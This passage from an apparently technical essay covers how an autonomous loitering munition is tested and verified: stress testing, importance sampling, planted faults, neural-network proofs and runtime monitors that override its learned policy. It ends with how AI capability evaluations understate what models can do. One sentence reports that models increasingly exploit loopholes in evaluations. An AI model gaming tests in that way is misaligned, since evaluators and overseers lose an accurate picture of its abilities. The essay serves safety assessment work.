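He compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw in their targeting software, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles would be worse, because it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

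All copies of a weapon normally share the same software, so if an enemy finds a trick that works on one munition, it will probably work on all of them. Thousands of human soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. At a failure rate of one in 2,000, a weapon would make about 50 wrongful attacks in 100,000 sorties, and all 50 could occur on the night a new decoy appears rather than being spread evenly.

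Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that, given enough time, accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and pass failures on quickly. The theory gives no accident rate for any particular weapon, so these accidents might still be rarer than the errors of human crews.

Scharre's remedy is to have a person approve each attack. The strongest evidence against relying on this is his own account of the Tornado, in which a person approved the attack. He acknowledges that Patriot operators trusted the automation too much. His case for human approval rests more on stopping a second mistake than on preventing the first. After one wrongful attack, operators who must approve each shot can refuse the next, while a fully autonomous drone may keep attacking. This advantage doesn't depend on a correct estimate of the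 failure rate.

### Checking the simulator against reality

Developers can reduce u only by comparing the simulator with the world. They usually fly the weapon on a range, record the weather, signals and movements, and then simulate the same flight. If the real weapon turned toward a truck and the simulated one did not, something in the model is wrong. DARPA's air combat program similarly planned to move from simulation to small unmanned aircraft and then to full-size ones, as DeMay and colleagues describe.

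The zero-failure bound also applies to these comparisons. If 300 randomly chosen live flights all match their simulations, the developers can say with 95% confidence that the simulator is wrong about no more than 1% of such flights. At ten flights a day, this takes a month. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 matching flights, which would take more than eight years. The developers can inexpensively estimate how often the weapon fails in simulation, but they still need live flights to find out how closely the simulation matches the real world.

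Harel and colleagues recommend that simulation languages include a way to state each simplification clearly. A reviewer could then see, for instance, that hills do not block radio signals in the model, and order live flights behind hills. Live flights on a peacetime range also leave some conditions untested, however, and the recommendation would not help with simplifications that the developers don't know they have made.

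Records from actual operations can reveal some of what a simulation leaves out. They are hard to get from a munition that destroys itself, unless it transmits its data first. Sparrow and colleagues note that limits on space, weight and power can also restrict the recording equipment a weapon carries. Commanders may also have reasons not to record. In 1991, the Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Army learned of the clock error from their recordings two weeks before the attack on Dhahran.

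## Searching for failures instead of sampling

If the munition makes a wrongful attack once in 100,000 patrols, testers who draw scenarios at random will simulate about 100,000 patrols for each wrongful attack they find. They can usually find one much sooner by using a second program to search for it. This program uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, whereas a covering array fixes its runs in advance.

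### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, the second program controls the environment of the system under test, which for the munition could include wind, traffic and the actions of radar crews. Testers first define a failure, such as a dive on the wrong emitter. At each step of a simulated patrol, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a radar switching off, and the simulator computes how the munition responds. The program receives a score for the run and uses it to choose disturbances in later runs.

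Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, built this score from three parts:

- If the run ends in a failure, the program gets a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, the program loses points according to how far the system was from failing. For the munition, this could be how far the software's confidence in a wrong emitter stayed below the 90% at which it dives.
- At every step, the program also gets the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which is a larger penalty for less likely disturbances.

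Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total penalty reflects how unlikely the whole sequence is. Suppose the program can cause a wrongful attack with a 1-in-1,000 gust followed by a 1-in-100 radar shutdown. The penalty for this sequence is 6.9 + 4.6 = 11.5 points. If a single 1-in-10,000 event also causes the attack, its penalty is 9.2 points, so the program ranks that route higher.

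Lee and colleagues used an algorithm that often repeats choices that have scored well, but gives a bonus to choices it has rarely tried. After a set number of runs, it outputs the run with the highest score. If that run contains a failure, the failure is the most likely one the algorithm found, though a more likely one may exist. Testers can replay the run step by step.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. They defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 simulated encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found failures in 18 of the encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none.

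Many of these failures were very improbable, such as those in which a pilot first did the opposite of what the system advised. But the search also found a more important problem in encounters between three aircraft. All three systems could receive conflicting messages and give their pilots the same instruction, so the aircraft converged without separating vertically.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and rewarded the search only when exactly one of them failed. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only its predecessor failed. The munition's developers could use this method after each update to look for failures that the old version did not have.

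The search would need a different score for a weapon, however. The score should penalize improbable gusts and passing trucks, but not improbable enemy actions, because an enemy can create rare situations at will.

Researchers still use the method. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failure but doesn't estimate how often failures occur. Importance sampling can do both. Testers make dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then correct for this when they calculate the failure rate.

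They start with the probability p(x) that scenario x occurs in actual use. They then choose a different set of probabilities, q(x), that favors dangerous scenarios, and draw n scenarios from it. Each run that fails counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one, and runs that pass count as zero. The estimated failure rate is the total divided by n:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes.

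Suppose the munition attacks a weather radar whenever the radar goes silent between 400 and 500 meters away, which happens on one real patrol in 100,000. The testers make it happen in half of their runs. Each resulting failure then counts as 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002 failures. In 10,000 runs, they see about 5,000 failures, and the formula gives

5,000 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

This is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000, with a 95% margin of error of about 2% of that rate. Random sampling would need about a billion runs to be as precise.

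In practice, testers don't know in advance which scenarios are dangerous, so they have to guess or train a program to find good values of q. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one approach for self-driving cars, which is to combine several sampling distributions that together cover every separate group of dangerous scenarios.

### How many runs these methods save

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 *Nature* paper by Feng, Sun and colleagues, reported some of the largest savings in testing. The team trained a program to control the traffic around a self-driving car. Most vehicles drove as people do, but at selected moments the program could make one of them do something dangerous, such as cut in. A crash counted as a failure. To make training feasible, the team discarded the moments when no crash was near, which made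 up more than 99% of their highway simulations.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 meters per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
| Simulated highway, 25 kilometers per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
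| Real car on a highway track with virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban track with virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

These counts leave out the runs used to train the program, but the same trained program also worked on a second driving system, where it reduced the number of runs needed about a thousandfold.

For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic, and the crash rates agreed. Nobody could do the same check with a real car on a track. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the other vehicles but not the weather, so their tests would miss a failure that occurs only in fog.

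The more recent *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a weaker demonstration of speed but more informative about faults. It tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban course and estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Random sampling would also have worked at this crash rate, because about 10,000 simulated miles would contain 30 crashes. At the human rate, 30 crashes would take 10 million miles.

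The tests also revealed a fault that Liu and colleagues were not looking for. When another vehicle edged into a roundabout, the car sometimes planned a new path around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it.

Liu and colleagues gave the driving software the exact positions of other vehicles, so it did not have to detect them with its own sensors. If the munition's testers did the same, they would not test what may be its hardest task, telling an air-defense radar from other emitters.

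Language models can now write the scenarios too. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) had one model place other cars around a simulated self-driving car and set their speeds. A more capable model gave it new advice whenever progress stalled. About 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for an evolutionary search and 64% for an earlier method that used a language model. The evolutionary search found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 compared with 136 for the two-model method, though its results varied more.

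The 91% is not a crash rate, because the models could choose very unlikely traffic and Ghazal and colleagues did not reweight the results. Only about 60% of the collisions were avoidable, according to their rough test of whether the car had room to swerve or stop. The models in this study could only choose speeds and positions on a grid around the car, so they could not introduce a new kind of situation. A less restricted language model might suggest situations that engineers overlook, such as a technician shutting down a weather radar.

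Many failures may come from only a few causes. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) reports that with a budget of 50 tests, adaptive methods for testing AI agents achieved 66% to 86% of the best possible result, but warns that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse or more severe ones.

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) wrote in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that adversarial testing would be especially important to the Department of Defense because rare but catastrophic failures are harder to avoid in military settings than in commercial ones. The department now recommends automated searches for unusual results and for conditions where a small change has a large effect on behavior. Its 2025 guidebook refers testers to the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed for unmanned vehicles, but the section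 on these searches gives no figures for how many runs they save.

### When the search misses a group of failures

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q is above zero for every scenario that can occur in actual use and cause a failure. Otherwise, the estimate leaves some failures out, and no one can tell from the results.

Region A is the set of attacks on silent weather radars, with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Suppose the munition also attacks the navigation radar of any riverboat it passes, which happens on one patrol in 10,000. These attacks are region B. The search program found region A early and got good scores there, so it kept choosing scenarios with weather radars and never included a riverboat.

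The testers still see about 5,000 failures in 10,000 runs and still report 1 wrongful attack in 100,000 patrols, with a margin of error of 2%. The true rate is

1/100,000 + 1/10,000 = 11/100,000

This is 11 times the reported rate. The margin of error is narrow because it measures only how much the estimate would vary if the testers drew more scenarios from the same q. Running a million more would shrink the margin further, but the estimate would still be wrong.

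Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, measured an error of this kind. They used a mathematical test problem with three separate failure regions, and obtained the true failure rate from 100 million random samples. A standard method that adjusts q as it goes tended to overlook the third region. They repeated the estimate 50 times at each of four levels of rarity, from the most common failures to the rarest:

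| Failures | Error in the average estimate | Spread between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | 2% | 61% |
| Less common | 15% | 32% |
| Rare | 23% | 18% |
| Rarest | 24% | 7% |

Repeated runs agreed more closely as their estimates got worse, so a tester who judged the method by its consistency would have trusted it most when it was least accurate. Gao and Karniadakis reduced the error for the rarest failures to 8% by also drawing samples from farther out, but the spread between runs was then 15%.

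Another remedy is to keep drawing some scenarios at their natural frequency, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. They point out that this eventually covers every failure but could take a very long time. If the munition's testers reserved 1,000 of their 10,000 runs for this, those runs would have only about a 10% chance of including a riverboat. If one did appear, that failure would count as ten, and the estimate would be about nine times the true rate.

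A large batch of ordinary random runs would be a better check in this case. The slower simulator could complete 100,000 runs in about five hours, and about ten would include an attack on a riverboat. But if region B had a probability of 1 in 10 million, these runs would probably miss it too.

### Failures that nobody defined

Testers also have to define the failure before the search begins, because the program uses that definition to calculate a score. A search for dives on the wrong emitter could produce thousands of flights that circle low over a hospital and report none of them.

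Once testers define a failure, the search can still find causes they never thought of. For example, Lee and colleagues specified how close two aircraft had to come to count as a failure, but not what the pilots would do to bring them that close. But a search cannot solve the test oracle problem, because it relies on the oracle to recognize a failure. Searches for unusual results don't need a rule against each behavior, though testers still have to choose what to measure.

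### Planting faults to test the search

When a search returns no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which was true for the encounters where they found no failure. Testers can gauge how much evidence an empty search provides by planting faults and seeing whether the search finds them.

One team makes copies of the munition's policy and adds a fault to each. For example, one copy might attack any emitter on a bridge. A second team, which doesn't know what the faults are, runs its usual search on every copy. The share of faults the second team finds is the search's detection rate, s.

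Suppose that before the search, an official thinks there is a probability P that the real policy has a fault of this kind. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

P(1 − s) / (P(1 − s) + 1 − P)

If P is 50% and the search finds 90% of such faults, an empty search reduces the probability to about 9%. If the search finds only 30% of them, the probability is still 41%. If it can't find any of them, the probability should stay at 50%.

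The detection rate is uncertain. Even if the search finds all 30 planted faults, the zero-failure bound means it could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. Testers should also plant faults that vary in rarity, such as some that appear on one patrol in 1,000 and others on one in 10 million, to learn how rare a fault must be before the search starts to miss it.

Testers can also plant faults to estimate how many real ones remain, a method Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s. Suppose they plant 20 faults, and the search finds 15 of them along with 6 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the search has also found about 75% of the real ones, so there were about 8 and about 2 remain. Researchers who measure what AI models can do run a similar check with reference models whose abilities they already know.

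Testers can get similar evidence from failures they already know about. Lee and colleagues' search found conflicting messages that the ACAS X developers had already identified as a problem, so it had in effect passed a small test. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) reports that a search covered 97% of the crash scenarios and 84% of all safety-critical scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving system. Testers can't calculate such percentages for a new weapon because they don't know how many such scenarios there are to find.

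The main weakness of planted faults is that they may be easier to find than real ones. People can plant only faults they can imagine, and they tend to choose triggers the simulator can produce and failures the oracle can detect. A real fault, especially one that earlier tests missed, may depend on eight conditions at once or on something the search never varies.

Some planted faults may instead be harder to find than real ones. If a fault has an abrupt trigger, the munition may behave perfectly until the exact condition occurs, so the search has no near misses to follow. A real fault in a learned policy might show up gradually, as the software's confidence in the wrong target rises. Testers therefore can't assume that the true detection rate is a fixed amount below the measured one.

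The munition's testers could make the check more realistic by using faults from earlier versions of the weapon. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that may help. It takes a failure of a self-driving car and generates new scenarios that keep the cause, such as two vehicles with conflicting routes, but change details like the weather. Developers can use these scenarios to check whether the fault is still there after a software change. The testers could similarly put old faults back into copies of the policy and see how many the search finds, although this would only cover faults that somebody eventually discovered.

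## What proofs and enforced limits can exclude

A search that finds no fault, however thorough, leaves some probability that one remains. For certain behaviors, engineers can get stronger assurance by proving that the software never produces the behavior or by adding a mechanism that stops the weapon before it acts that way.

Engineers write a proof by analyzing the software instead of running it. They can then learn things they couldn't learn from simulation runs that pass, such as which scenarios the software treats alike or how fast its behavior can change.

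### How to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. For a neural network, engineers specify a region of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in that region. A verification tool then tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. The tool may run out of time before doing either.

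Suppose a tiny network decides whether the munition dives. It takes two signal strengths, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, y − x)

score = a + b

The munition dives if the score is above 1.5. Engineers want to prove that this never happens, but they can't test every case because there are infinitely many pairs of x and y.

The tool first calculates ranges. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide, because it extends above 1.5. The calculation didn't account for a and b being unable to both be large.

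The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least as large as y, b is 0 and the score equals a, which is at most 1. If x is smaller than y, a is 0 and the score equals b, which is also at most 1. The munition dives in neither case, and the tool has proved this for every possible pair without running the network.

Many real networks consist of units like a and b, which either output zero or pass their value on. A network with 300 of them may need up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Good tools avoid nearly all of these cases by computing tighter ranges and splitting only where a range is still too wide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in this annual contest combine these two steps and run them on graphics chips.

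### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers tried replacing a very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks. Each has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a sharp left turn.

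In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a verification tool called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property was roughly that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The competition now includes 186 of these checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2026, three tools settled them all, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. PyRAT, a French tool, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

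Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for violations near the most extreme outputs. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds, a verdict its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". It found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu counterexamples. But on 21 checks of networks that generate images, the organizers penalized two of its answers, apparently because it had declared properties true that other tools refuted.

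Even a correct proof about an ACAS Xu network covers only one advisory at one moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move. Some checks in the competition cover this kind of repeated interaction by combining a controller and a model of the vehicle into one network. They test whether every state marked as safe leads only to other safe states. Three tools settled all 12 of these checks, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but the systems had only two to six variables.

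### Larger networks and very small regions

The table shows how the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, did on networks of different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
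| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognition of 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet16 has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet the winner proved every VGGNet16 property it was given. The input region being checked and the type of network matter more than size alone. In some of the VGGNet16 checks, only a single pixel could change. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are hard to verify even when tiny because they use more complicated arithmetic.

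Most checks of image classifiers test whether the network's answer stays the same when one chosen picture changes slightly. For the transformers, each color value could move up or down by one step on a scale of 255. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values, so this allows up to 3^3,072 pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. No simulator could test more than a tiny fraction of them. But a person could hardly tell the pictures apart, and none shows the object from a different side.

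In the indoor recognition checks, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter, which the munition would cover in a fifth of a microsecond at 50 meters per second. Proofs of this kind can show that slight sensor noise won't change an answer, but not that the munition will recognize a radar throughout its approach.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this sacrifices some accuracy. One such network in the competition report correctly classified 84% of ordinary test pictures. The winning tool could prove for only 66% of the pictures that the network's answer was right and would stay the same under any change of up to two steps.

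The proofs also have to be right. Many tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers, so a result very close to a threshold could differ in the actual weapon. The tools also have bugs. On the competition's main set of checks, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, and the winner gave one. ACT, which ranked tenth, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. Those checks would reveal few false proofs, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had mostly removed cases with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

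### AI-written proofs for ordinary code

Separate checking is already standard in much work on ordinary software. An engineer writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows. An AI model can therefore safely write the proof instead. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again.

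The main obstacle to formal verification used to be cost. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense still listed expensive tools and the need for specialized expertise as drawbacks of the method.

A year later, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported a project that greatly weakens this objection. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code that a processor executes, not just the source code. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they total 180 million lines.

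The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Claude turned their existing tests, which try many inputs and check that the program doesn't crash, into specifications that require it not to crash on any input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the limit at 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that length has more than 150 million digits.

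Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that Google's trillions of test inputs a day had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence that software can pass a very large number of test runs and still contain undiscovered bugs.

### What cheap proofs change for a weapon

Much of the munition's software is ordinary code that reads messages, keeps time, calculates positions and controls warhead arming. Developers could now plausibly prove that this code won't crash on any input up to a stated size, and repeat the proof after each update. Researchers set a military precedent when they put formally verified software on an unmanned helicopter in an earlier DARPA program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems.

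Proofs can also reveal conditions that nobody thought to test. To prove that the Patriot radar's search area never shifts by more than 50 meters, the developers would have had to state how long the computer could run and how fast a target could fly. They would not have needed to think of running time as a test factor first, because the clock was already in the code. Likewise, a proof that the F-22's software works at every longitude would have had to cover the date line.

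However, someone still has to write the right specification. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics. About 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one its readers care about. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models.

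The proofs about the 123 libraries also assume a particular model of the processor and operating system. This assumption is fairly safe because engineers designed both and documented how they should behave. A proof about the whole munition would need a model of hills, rain and radar crews, and would have the same gaps as a simulator built from that model.

### Properties that engineers can and cannot write down

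Some limits on a weapon are easy to state exactly. If the patrol area is a square five kilometers on each side, and x and y are distances in meters from one corner, "inside the area" means

0 ≤ x ≤ 5,000 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 5,000

More complicated boundaries need more inequalities, but no one has to interpret them. "No more than 30 minutes after launch" is just as clear.

The rule "Never attack a civilian vehicle" is different because the munition's camera produces a grid of numbers, and nobody has a formula that separates every grid showing a civilian vehicle from every grid that doesn't. Engineers could use another neural network to define "civilian vehicle", but a proof that two networks classify images the same way is little help if both misclassify an ambulance as a radar truck. They could also use labeled photographs, but the proof would cover only small changes to those photographs.

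In a more ambitious approach from the competition, a generator network takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A tool then checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly for every picture in a stated range. Two tools settled 20 of the 21 checks, in networks with up to 68 million parameters. This approach allows much larger changes than altering pixels slightly, but it covers only pictures the generator can make, so the proof excludes a truck covered in mud if the generator never draws one.

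Some categories can't be defined exactly in terms of pixels. A truck full of ammunition and a truck full of milk can look identical, even though only one may be a lawful target. Any rule that uses the picture alone must treat them the same, so it will get one of them wrong.

### How runtime assurance works

Engineers can limit what a learned policy can do without proving anything about it. In runtime assurance, a simple, checked mechanism monitors the policy while the weapon operates and overrides it if the policy is about to cross a set limit. The Department of Defense describes this mechanism as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software.

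Suppose the munition must stay inside its patrol area. Several times a second, a monitor reads its position, speed and direction. A switching rule uses these readings to check whether the munition could still turn back in time if the policy kept control for another moment. If it couldn't, the monitor disconnects the policy and hands control to a backup controller, which can only turn the munition around, fly it to an empty spot and disarm the warhead.

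The switch has to happen before the munition reaches the boundary. Suppose it flies at 50 meters per second straight toward the edge, with a wind of 10 meters per second behind it. If it banks at 45 degrees, the turn will carry it about 340 meters farther before it starts to come back. It can travel another 6 meters between checks if the monitor checks ten times a second, and its measured position may be wrong by 10 meters. The total is

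340 + 6 + 10 = 356 meters

Switching 500 meters from the edge would leave the aircraft a little over two seconds to roll into the turn. But a 500-meter strip along every edge takes up 36% of a five-by-five-kilometer patrol area. A better rule would use the aircraft's current direction, since an aircraft flying parallel to the edge needs less room.

The warhead needs its own limits. The monitor could control the arming circuit and allow arming only if the predicted point of impact is inside the area, with a margin for error. If a dive takes up to 15 seconds, the monitor must also block new dives after 29 minutes and 45 seconds, or the munition could strike after its 30-minute limit.

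The monitor and backup controller use only a few measurements and simple arithmetic, so engineers can verify them much more easily than the policy. The engineers need to prove that whenever the monitor leaves the policy in control, the backup can still keep the munition inside the area. This proof doesn't depend on what the policy does, so it still holds after retraining as long as the aircraft and the limits stay the same.

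### What the limits exclude

If these mechanisms work, the munition will not strike a hospital three kilometers outside the boundary. This holds whether the policy mistook the hospital for a radar, an enemy tricked it, or training produced a tactic that nobody imagined. Engineers can therefore exclude strikes outside the boundary without listing every possible cause. The remaining risks are a failure of the navigation, clock, monitor, backup or arming circuit, and errors in the assumptions about wind and flight.

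Position is the most exposed of these. If an enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the measured position by two kilometers, the monitor will enforce a boundary two kilometers from the real one. The munition could also carry motion sensors, which need no outside signal but become less accurate over time. The monitor could then disarm the warhead if the two measurements differ by more than the sensors' normal error. An enemy could still stop attacks by interfering with satellite navigation, but would find it harder to redirect them.

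The backup controller is safe only if its destination is safe. A field that was empty on last week's map may now hold a refugee camp, and the controller cannot detect the change. The Department of Defense also warns that the safety boundary is hard to define when it depends on many variables. If the boundary is wrong, a monitor that enforces it perfectly can still allow unsafe behavior.

Within the patrol area and the half hour, the policy can still choose targets in ways nobody foresaw. For example, the munition can dive on a weather radar if the area contains one. But the limits cap the damage, because a munition with one warhead can attack only once, and commanders can check a small area for schools and clinics beforehand. Those who approve the weapon can make such limits a condition of its use.

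Engineers could narrow the choice further with rules about quantities the weapon measures. For example, the monitor could block any dive on an emitter outside a stated band of radio frequencies. That would exclude most broadcasting stations and phone masts, but not weather radars, which transmit at around 3 gigahertz, as many air-defense radars do. The monitor could also block dives on emitters that fall silent, which would have saved the weather radar in the earlier example. But engineers would have had to foresee that attack to write the rule, and any enemy crew could then protect its radar by switching it off.

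## The same limit in measuring what AI models can do

Engineers can put firm limits on the munition because it has only a few ways to act. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write text and computer code on almost any subject and operate a computer if someone connects it to one. Before releasing a model, its developers give it test tasks to find out whether it could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. If it fails them all, they still can't rule out that it could help, much as the munition's developers can't rule out unanticipated behavior after a series of passing runs.

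### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's score depends on how people use the model. They can reword the request, add worked examples, connect the model to a web browser, let it compute for longer before it answers, or train it further. Elicitation is the use of such methods to try to get the best performance from a model.

A model's capability at a task is its best result over all these methods. If E is the set of methods and s(e) is the model's score with method e, then

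capability = the maximum of s(e) over every e in E

Evaluators can try only some of the methods. Suppose they try three and get scores of 20%, 35% and 50%. The capability is then at least 50%, but these results don't rule out a fourth method that would score 90%. The best measured score is therefore a lower bound on the capability.

The logic is the same as for the munition's behavior. One success proves that a model can do a task, but failed attempts don't prove that it can't unless they cover every method. The success also has to be genuine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, and a model that passes that way hasn't shown the ability that the test was meant to measure.

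Taken literally, this definition of capability is too broad, because enough further training could teach almost any model almost anything. Evaluators can limit E to methods within some budget, such as those a criminal group could use in three months with $100,000. That still leaves far more prompts, tools and training sets than anyone could try.

Even a single method can give different results from one attempt to the next. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 1% by the zero-failure bound. At that rate, someone who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most for tasks where a user can easily tell whether an attempt worked, such as breaking into a computer.

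### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of simple puzzle games. At each step, the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of colored squares and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, and 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

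*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% in an adapted one. Judged by standard scores alone, Gemini seems to be 31 percentage points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2%. A reader who saw only those scores would not know that Gemini could nearly complete the test in an adapted setup.

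The two setups use the same model with different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it keeps between requests. In the standard harness, the model can carry information forward only by writing notes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can continue working from them.

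Evaluators also have to choose how much computation the model spends on reasoning before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the previous version of Astra at six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
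| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator who ran only the low setting in the standard harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%. Trying all six settings would have raised the reported figure to 62.7%, which is still far too low. The best setting is also hard to guess. In the standard harness, a little reasoning gave a worse score than none, and someone who turned reasoning off to save money would have paid about twice as much as at the maximum setting for a less informative result.

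ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defends the standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It now reports both scores. The standard score is useful to a customer comparing models, but an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities needs the highest score that any available setup can produce.

### Gains after a first evaluation

Better test setups often appear after the first results are out. In July 2026, OpenAI found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored surprisingly low on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on two general settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. With these settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the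 first.

The model's overall score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder. François Chollet, who devised the test, accepted such settings as fair if they were not developed for the test, if all users can turn them on, and if testers report the settings and the cost.

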